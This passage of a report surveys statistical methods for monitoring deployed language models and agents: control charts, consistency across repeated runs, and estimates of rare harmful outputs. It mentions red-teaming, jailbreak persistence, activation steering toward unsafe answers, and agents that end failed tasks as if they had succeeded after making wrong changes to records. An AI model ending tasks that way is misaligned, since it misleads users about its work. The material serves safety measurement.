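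The alternative is to chart the number of good outputs between failures, or the time between them. *Improving Medication Safety for Patients with Adrenal Insufficiency*, a hospital study, charted medication errors in the emergency department on a p-chart and, for a rarer type of error, plotted the number of days between errors.

A single gap contains little information, because two failures can occur close together by chance. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.135% for each gap, the company would have to ignore any gap longer than about 13 answers. Some charts therefore count the outputs up to the second, third or later failure. In the example, the fifth failure normally arrives after 50,000 answers. If the company investigates whenever five failures arrive within 19,700 answers and then starts a new count, a false alarm will occur about once in 2,000 days. Detecting a tripling of the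 failure rate will take about 47 days, half as long as when the company investigates two failures on the same day.

Forty-seven days is still a long time for a severe failure, and a better chart can't make up for having so few graded answers. If an automatic check can recognise the failure, the company could run it on all of its traffic and chart the result.

### Special causes in a model service

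In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for treating a deployed language model as a process to monitor. Xie notes that users' prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its rules for refusing requests can all change. The paper sets out a position and reports no data.

A company that rents a model may not hear about every update, so changes can be hard to notice. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests running successive versions of a system on a fixed set of requests and measuring how often the outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. Sampling alone can change some outcomes, so the company should first measure how often two runs of the same version differ. This measure misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same, so the framework pairs it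 with a check for correctness.

Switching judges can look like a change in the model. In *Agent Capsules* (2026), which tests teams of AI agents, Claude Opus scored identical outputs about 0.17 lower than GPT-4o did, on a scale from 0 to 1. When either judge scored the same output repeatedly, the standard deviation was only 0.012 to 0.032. A company that switched judges halfway through a chart would therefore see a jump far outside its control limits, even though the answers were no better or worse.

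A fixed set of prompts and a stored set of graded answers help to find the cause of an alarm. If the judge gives the stored answers different scores than before, the judge has changed. If its scores are steady and failures rise on live traffic but not on the fixed prompts, the users' questions have probably changed. If failures rise on the fixed prompts too, that suggests a change in the model, its instructions or its tools.

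The company also has to decide when to recalculate its limits. In simulations, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) found that fixed limits set off alarms when agents legitimately learn, while limits that update automatically can miss a decline that is gradual enough. Recalculating the limits after a known and intended change is therefore safer than letting them follow the latest data.

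### Control charts on deployed AI

Most published work on charting AI systems concerns medical tools that predict or classify. Feng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that hospitals set up units to monitor these tools as they already monitor other parts of care. They illustrated the idea with a hypothetical system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. They also noted that the correct answer may arrive long after the prediction, for example when a model predicts whether a patient will develop a second cancer. A hospital can chart the model's inputs in the meantime, but a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse.

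A successful tool can also appear to fail. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how a warning may lead doctors to give a treatment that prevents the predicted illness, so the prediction counts as wrong. The tool's measured accuracy therefore falls as it prevents more harm.

Hospitals have been slow to adopt systematic monitoring. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe current practice as ad hoc and sporadic. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

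In one of the more realistic trials, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial systems that read chest X-rays. They used stored images from two British hospital trusts to simulate deployment. For each type of finding, a CUSUM chart compared the system's outputs with the number of positive results expected from the patients' age and sex. Only one trust had usable data for this analysis, with 898 images. The charts detected changes there in three types of finding for one system and one type for the other.

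Some of these signals may be due to chance. Each chart had a false-alarm probability of about 5%, so 40 charts would produce two signals on average even if both systems were stable. The vendors made no updates during the study, so there was no known change to test the charts against. The charts also tracked how often the systems reported a finding, not whether they were right. The trial shows that hospitals can run such charts, but it is weak evidence that the alarms are useful. Some of its authors also work for the company that makes the platform.

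There is even less evidence on language models. Practitioners recommend control charts for chatbots, but they mostly offer examples, without measured rates of detection and false alarms. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured false alarms for a set of checks that a new version of an agent must pass before release. When nothing had changed, the seven measures together gave a false alarm 4.5% of the time, within the 5% target. But these checks compare versions at release and don't monitor a service from day to day.

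*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) is the most direct test of control charts on language model outputs. Three older models tracked budgets, stocks and similar quantities through conversations of 100 turns. When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns. There was no stable period from which to calculate the charts' limits, because the decline began at the first turn.

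The measures that don't require knowing the correct answer were little help. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a company charting that similarity would have seen a slight improvement in consistency.

Şenol also tested the charts on conversations in which the questions became harder at known points. The model received a correct summary at each turn, which prevented the collapse. A CUSUM chart of accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B, partly because the chart couldn't give an alarm before turn 40. A revised chart detected the change in 14 of 18 conversations for Llama but also gave false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty stayed the same.

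The larger problem was that one conversation contains too little data. In Şenol's simulations, a chart of a single conversation reliably detected a change only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, while the real changes were between 10 and 30 points. Combining 6 conversations at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. A company with many users can combine far more, so it should chart results across users rather than within each conversation.

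## Consistency across repeated runs of one task

A control chart pools results from many tasks, so it can't show whether a task that succeeded today would succeed again tomorrow. Testers check this by running the same task several times. Repeated runs matter most for agents, which may take dozens of steps to finish a task and can make a mistake at any of them.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

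Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds on one run of a task. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k scores are averages over its tasks. With a single run per task (k = 1), both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

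Suppose agent C succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent D always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. Both have a mean success rate of 90%. Over eight runs, C has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. For D, both figures are 90%.

A company that used pass^8 to choose between the agents would pick D, but the two fail equally often on any single run. C's users can try again, and a second attempt raises their chance of success to 99%, while D never succeeds for users whose tasks it can't do. D's advantage is that it fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can debug a fixed, identifiable set of failures or put guardrails around it, which they can't do when different tasks fail on each run.

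Retrying also requires someone to notice that the first attempt failed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. In 81% of the failed runs analysed, the agent ended the conversation normally after making at least one change to the company's records. A customer would often have had no reason to ask again, and a second attempt might have added another wrong change.

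For a given mean success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails. With a mean of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and a higher value means the failures are more concentrated on particular tasks.

Testers have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard method. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the share that contain only failures. A common shortcut, (c/n)^k, overestimates pass^k on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. If 19 of 20 runs succeeded, the shortcut puts pass^20 at 36%, while the standard estimate is zero.

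A perfect record on a few runs is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since an agent that fails a task one time in ten still has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row. More runs of the same tasks also can't make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a mean success rate of 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have reported a standard error of only 2.5 points.

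### The outcome-consistency score

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of outcome consistency that didn't depend on how often an agent succeeds. For each task they calculate

(2p − 1)²

and then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent C scores 0.64 and agent D scores 1. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the number is of little use to a buyer without the success rate beside it.

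The formula rescales the variance within prompts. When outcomes are 1 or 0, the variance over repeated runs of one task is p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p).

A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. With K runs, the expected score for a task with success probability p is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K. An analyst can correct an average score S by calculating (K × S − 1)/(K − 1), which turns 0.2 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. The error matters most when comparing studies that used different numbers of runs. Within one study, it preserves the order of the models on average but shrinks the differences between them.

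Figures quoted from an early preprint of the study may not match the published version, because readers found a mistake in the preprint's outcome-consistency calculation.

### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults.

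Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used on the same task varied widely. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

That overall score measures consistency across repeated runs less than its name suggests, because outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of it. The score is the average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score. The study's separate results for outcome consistency are better evidence that repeated runs remain a problem.

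Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. The formula may also partly explain this, since a small model that fails the hard tasks every time gets the maximum consistency score on them.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), however, found that the stronger of two models was more consistent. The study tested agents that look for the causes of faults in computer systems, running each model three times on each case. The weaker model solved 32–36% of cases in some runs but not all, compared with 7–8% for the stronger model. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, so most of its advantage came from repeating its successes. Two models are too few to show how consistency changes with capability in general,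 but the result shows that a more capable model need not be less consistent.

Training can have a similar effect. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on business tasks. The trained version's success rate on a single run was 4 to 15 points higher, depending on the type of business. But there was no statistically significant difference in how often the two versions succeeded at least once in 5 or 20 runs (pass@5 and pass@20). Most likely, training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes.

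The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study's online dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, draws the same conclusions and mentions no newer models. The evidence on newer models comes from other benchmarks.

### Newer models with nearly equal means

Li and colleagues ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. An agent passed only if it left the company's database in exactly the right state, and on some tasks its final message also had to meet certain requirements. The results for four of the models show how much a mean can conceal:

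| Model | Mean success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra resembles agent D, and Kimi-K3 resembles agent C. Their means differ by less than one point, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed in every run and nearly five times as many that it never passed. The table uses direct counts of tasks. Li and colleagues report somewhat higher pass^20 figures for Astra (46.9%) and Kimi-K3 (17.6%) because they used the shortcut formula.

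Some of the variation may come from the test itself. Another language model played the customer, and it sometimes made statements that its instructions didn't support. This erratic behavior could make an agent look less consistent than it is. Judge models flagged 1.7% of the customer's follow-up messages in sampled conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4, but human reviewers often disagreed with such flags, so the true rates are uncertain.

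There were similar gaps in auditing. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models complete 45 audit documents eight times each. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 44%, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 66% and had a pass^8 of 31%. If Opus 5.5 had been equally likely to pass every document, its pass^8 would have been only 5%, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain documents.

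These results depend heavily on the pass mark. An audit document passed only if it met every requirement on its checklist, which averaged ten items. Opus 5.5 met 96% of the requirements, so many of its failed documents probably missed only one or two. A more lenient pass mark would have raised its pass^8, though an auditor may not be able to accept a document with even one wrong figure.

An agent can also fail a task even though it can carry out the steps. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, running each procedure three times per model. In 31% of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps left out in a failed run were carried out in at least one of the other two runs.

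Measurements of consistency can be hard to repeat. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two rounds of tests of Anthropic's Sonnet model with the same settings. Results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% in the other, which used 50 of those tasks. If the 50 tasks had been chosen at random and the model had behaved the same way in both rounds, about 13 would have varied instead of 23. A company that compares two models on consistency should therefore repeat the whole comparison before relying on a small difference.

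### Where runs begin to differ

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe looked for the point at which runs diverge in a system the company had already deployed. The system answers questions about products by searching the documentation, and an agent decides what to search for and how many times. They ran 739 questions ten times each, and the system found the right page 61.5% of the time. It found the page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%, so for nearly one question in five it found the page in some runs but not others. Finding the right page isn't quite the same as giving the right answer, since another page may contain the same information and the agent can misread the page it finds.

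A judge model also compared the ten answers to each question in pairs. The two answers differed in about 24% of the 33,255 pairs. The average similarity in meaning was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match, so a company that looked only at the average could have missed how often the answers differed.

For each pair of differing answers, Gupta and colleagues identified the first step at which the two runs diverged. In 44% of the pairs it was a difference in the searches, and in 20% it was the number of searches the agent launched at the start. Only 18% of the pairs went through the same steps and differed in the final text alone, including 185 pairs whose answers contradicted each other on a fact. The shares depend on how different two searches must be to count as different, but they suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from planning. Gupta and colleagues propose setting the number of searches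 by a fixed rule, but haven't tested whether this would help.

Unclear instructions also cause inconsistency between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent based on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5.

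These gains are probably larger than ordinary users could achieve, because the researchers consulted the benchmark's grading scripts when rewriting the instructions. Still, the results mean that some apparent unreliability comes from agents choosing reasonably between two readings of a vague request. An agent could avoid this by asking the user which reading was right.

### Repeated safety prompts

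Refusals can also vary from run to run. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of safety and security risk. Across three answers to each prompt at temperature 0, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Broadwater then collected 100 answers to each prompt, still at temperature 0, and calculated how often each model failed.

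The gap between the models depended on what counted as a failure. Google's Gemma 3N produced harmful content in 5.4% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%, about a fourfold difference. Counting failures to refuse as well raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, an elevenfold difference. When gibberish also counted, GPT-OSS's rate rose to 7.8% and the difference fell to 2.5 times.

Broadwater concludes that models with comparable scores on a short test can fail at quite different rates under repeated sampling. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because scores of 0.77 and 0.99 aren't very close, and the short test used a different scoring scale. Fewer prompts had a perfect record over 100 answers than over three, but that would happen even with the same failure rate in both tests, because more answers give a model more chances to fail.

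Repeated runs are useful for finding prompts that fail occasionally. If a prompt produces a bad answer 1% of the time, three independent answers will miss the problem 97% of the time, and 100 answers will miss it 37% of the time. A developer who knows which prompts are risky can investigate them, whereas an average failure rate doesn't show where to look.

### Why results vary at temperature 0

Temperature 0 removes the random draw between tokens, but rounding differences that depend on the server's workload can still change the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can put "butter" ahead, and the rest of the text then builds on that word. Most token choices aren't this close, but a long answer has many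 chances for a near tie.

Different hardware or software can have the same effect, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which accuracy on the same test varied by ten percentage points or more between runs at temperature 0.

Engineers can remove the rounding differences by making the hardware add numbers in a fixed order, regardless of how many requests it is handling. The same prompt then produces the same text, but the model runs more slowly.

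Even temperature 0 and a fixed order of calculation don't make an agent's results repeatable, because the agent also reacts to web pages, software and people. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used both settings with three open-weight models. If every run had then been identical, each model's pass^3 would have equalled its single-run success rate. But one of the models, OpenCUA, had a single-run rate of 26% and a pass^3 of 18%. The remaining variation presumably came from the simulated desktop, where a window might take slightly longer to open in some runs. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

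Removing the randomness also had mixed effects on success. The pass^3 score rose from 12.5% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15% to 20.5% for another model, UI-TARS, but fell from 22% to 17% for a Qwen model. The most probable next token isn't always the best one, and a model that always picks it can repeat the same mistake on every run.

### What determinism can hide

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't make identical output their goal, because a deterministic test reveals only one of a model's possible answers. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely at temperature 0 but gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time under ordinary sampling. A tester who uses only temperature 0 will record no failures, however often they repeat the test. If the developer then deploys the model with ordinary sampling, about one in ten users who enter that prompt will get the dangerous answer.

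Deploying the model at temperature 0 would protect people who use exactly the same words. But a slightly different wording could make the dangerous answer the most probable one, and the model would then give it every time. Joshi and colleagues point out that this consistency also helps attackers, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will keep working.

Making a model's output deterministic can raise its consistency scores without making it more accurate. On Miller's true/false test, where the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1, ordinary sampling gives an outcome-consistency score of 1/3 and a pass^8 of 11%. At temperature 0, with identical output on every run, these rise to 1 and 50%, while the average score stays at one half. Users whose questions are now always answered correctly are better off, but the rest have lost any chance of a correct answer.

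This is a good reason not to treat a rise in either score as an improvement in itself. But determinism isn't necessarily harmful. If a model succeeds at most tasks more than half the time, always giving its most common answer can raise both its average success rate and its consistency. Identical output also makes it much easier to reproduce a fault and check that a repair has worked. Joshi and colleagues report that tests with many samples and varied prompts found failures that single deterministic runs had missed, but because these tests changed both the sampling and the prompts, it's hard to tell how much determinism contributed to the missed failures.

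One useful suggestion is to separate three goals: identical text, a stable distribution of answers, and a stable meaning. If a developer fixes the order of calculation and records the random seed for each run, the model can still sample answers at random, and anyone can replay a particular failure exactly. Testers can still estimate how often that failure happens by drawing many answers. For a model that will run at temperature 0, testers would learn more from rewording each prompt many times than from repeating it.

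## The lower tail: measuring rare and severe failures

Collecting 100 answers to each prompt will probably reveal a failure that occurs in 1% of answers. Much rarer failures also matter for a service with millions of users. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million queries is about 63%. A test of 3,000 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem.

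If a tester checks N independent outputs and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence would take about three million outputs and a reliable way to check them all.

### The lowest score among k answers

Worst-at-k is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. When scores are 1 or 0, it equals pass^k, because the lowest score is 1 only if all k answers succeed. When the scale has more than two scores, it also reflects how bad the worst answer is.

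OpenAI used this measure in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations published in May 2025. Doctors from 60 countries helped write the marking criteria, and GPT-4.1 applied them. The mean scores range from 0.32 for GPT-4o to 0.60 for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. TechRound reports that the worst of 16 answers could score a third below a model's average. A drop of that size would take o3 to 0.40, still above GPT-4o's average. Some drop is inevitable unless all the scores are identical, so comparing its size between models is more useful than treating it as a sign that high averages mask dangerous weaknesses, as the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) does.

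Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs*, made that comparison for six models that were available in mid-2025 and are now old. Each model answered each of 60 clinical cases ten times. As k rose from 1 to 10, MedGPT, a specialist medical model, lost about a third of its score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score ended below 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the drops for most models but largely preserved their order. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT.

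Judge errors also lower worst-at-k. If a judge wrongly gives 5% of good answers a very low score, at least one of ten good answers will get such a score on 40% of prompts. In the medical study, the judge model agreed only moderately with doctors (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the doctors agreed with one another hardly more (0.45).

Worst-at-k can miss model B's zeros. If every prompt carries a 1% risk of a zero, B's expected lowest score in ten answers is 73.3. Model A, which has an even chance of scoring 70 or 90 on every prompt, gets 70.0 and overtakes B only at k = 15. If B's zeros all come from one prompt in a hundred that always fails, its worst-at-k stays at 80.19 however large k is. A tester would see the problem immediately in the results for individual prompts, but not in the average over prompts.

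Some testers of agents now report the lower tail across tasks as well. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, had eight models download trade records from a simulated service that returned errors, duplicates and misleading rows. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the submitted records matched the correct ones. Each model did 50 runs, and two of them had almost the same mean:

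| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 is the better choice for a user who needs a score of 0.9, and Haiku is better for one who can't tolerate a collapse. But the evidence for choosing Haiku is thin, because the worst 20% consists of ten runs and a single zero lowers their average considerably. If GPT-5's worst run had scored 0.787, as Haiku's did, its CVaR would also have been 0.799.

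The software around a model can remove such differences. In the benchmark's original form, a fixed program retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. When Zhang and colleagues compared seven models in that setting, the submitted data was identical for all seven. A company whose own software handles these steps might never see GPT-5's result of zero.

Examining bad runs can also reveal a cause. GPT-4o solved one of the tasks in 14 of 30 further runs. It changed a wrong page number in its requests in all 14 successes and in none of the 16 failures. A developer can fix a fault like that without knowing exactly how often it occurs.

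### Ranking models by their whole distributions

Worst-at-k and CVaR both require choosing how much of the tail to examine. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing two distributions at every point. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how to rank language models this way.

Model X has first-order dominance over model Y if, for every score s,

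P(X ≤ s) ≤ P(Y ≤ s)

X has first-order dominance over Y if each quantile of X is at least as high as the same quantile of Y. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose X. Second-order dominance requires only that X's CVaR be at least as high as Y's for every share of worst outputs, up to 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. In that case, anyone who is averse to risk should choose X.

Neither model A nor model B dominates the other in either sense. A has the better CVaR for shares below about 7.4%, and B does above that. Such crossings are common, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each model is from dominating the other. For second-order dominance, they multiply each CVaR by its share of outputs and square the difference between the models at every share. They then calculate how much of the total comes from shares where each model has the worse CVaR.

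For A and B, this calculation strongly favours B. Only about 0.2% of the total counts against B, because multiplying by the share gives the smallest shares very little weight. The first-order version compares the quantiles directly and slightly favours A, with 40% of the total against A and 60% against B. A buyer who chose the second-order ranking because it is designed for cautious people would therefore get B, the model with the zeros.

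The method can still detect weaknesses that other rankings miss. Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of quality on 5,000 samples. Flan-T5, an older Google model, placed near the bottom of the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others. But all of these rankings depend on observed scores, so a failure too rare to appear in the sample can't affect them.

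### Simulating deployment

Testers can make a sample more relevant by using realistic conversations. OpenAI's deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often undesired behaviour occurs under conditions that resemble real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that the method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

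Realistic prompts don't make rare failures more frequent. In 100,000 simulated conversations, a behaviour with a rate of one in 10,000 would appear about ten times, typically give or take about three. A behaviour with a rate of one in a million would have a 90% chance of not appearing.

Red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that cause failures, produces far more failures to study. But these prompts aren't typical, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Researchers have tried several ways of estimating that rate without waiting for failures to occur naturally.

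### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that produces only safe answers in a test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

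They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that an answer shows the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means that it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1.7%.

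Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked it against 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a few must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

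Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller test sampled full answers, and the forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

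The forecasts assume that the straight line continues beyond the test data and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. They also checked the method only for increases of up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is an increase of six.

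*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the forecast can fail even when the test prompts and the later queries come from the same distribution. If one prompt in a hundred million is of an unusually dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion queries will contain about a hundred. The forecast line then describes only the common prompts and can be far too low.

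They found the same kind of error on real users' chatbot prompts that a classifier had marked as toxic. Here the risk was the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. Underestimates were less common in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, possibly because their prompts for each substance came from a single automated source.

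### Training for a predictable tail

No forecaster can predict the risk of rare prompts if the common ones contain no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the riskiest prompts in the test set, measure its prediction error on the riskiest prompts in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

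A model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest risk on new data rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method prevents this by ignoring any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk.

The main language-model experiment was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so most test sets of 44 prompts contained none, while most deployment sets of 891 contained at least one. Training that took the forecast into account reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training to lower the risk. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

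In a second experiment, an agent moved through a grid with rare traps. Training for predictability cut the error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to perform better did. The advantage over ordinary training therefore depends on the task.

Training against a risk score can make the score misleading. Here the score measured only whether the answer began with the password, so a model could have learned to reveal it later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer answers from each of two versions of a larger model, the original and the trained one. The original leaked the password in 388 answers and the trained version in none, which is good evidence that the training did more than delay the leaks.

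The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The method also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so it would mainly help a developer who needs repeated forecasts from small tests. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of only about three.

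### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Another approach, importance sampling, makes harmful answers common and then corrects the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the chance that a model will answer a particular prompt harmfully.

They first compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference to that activity as the model writes pushes it towards unsafe answers. They draw answers from this altered model and have a judge mark each one as harmful or not. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

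(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers drawn. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers drawn from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

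Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with those from sampling the original models 10,000 times per prompt. The two generally agreed, and importance sampling required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

The large samples also exposed failures that testing a single answer per request would miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

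Some of these cases may be judge errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The actual error rate was probably much lower, because the same judge flagged none of Olmo's answers for 82% of the requests.

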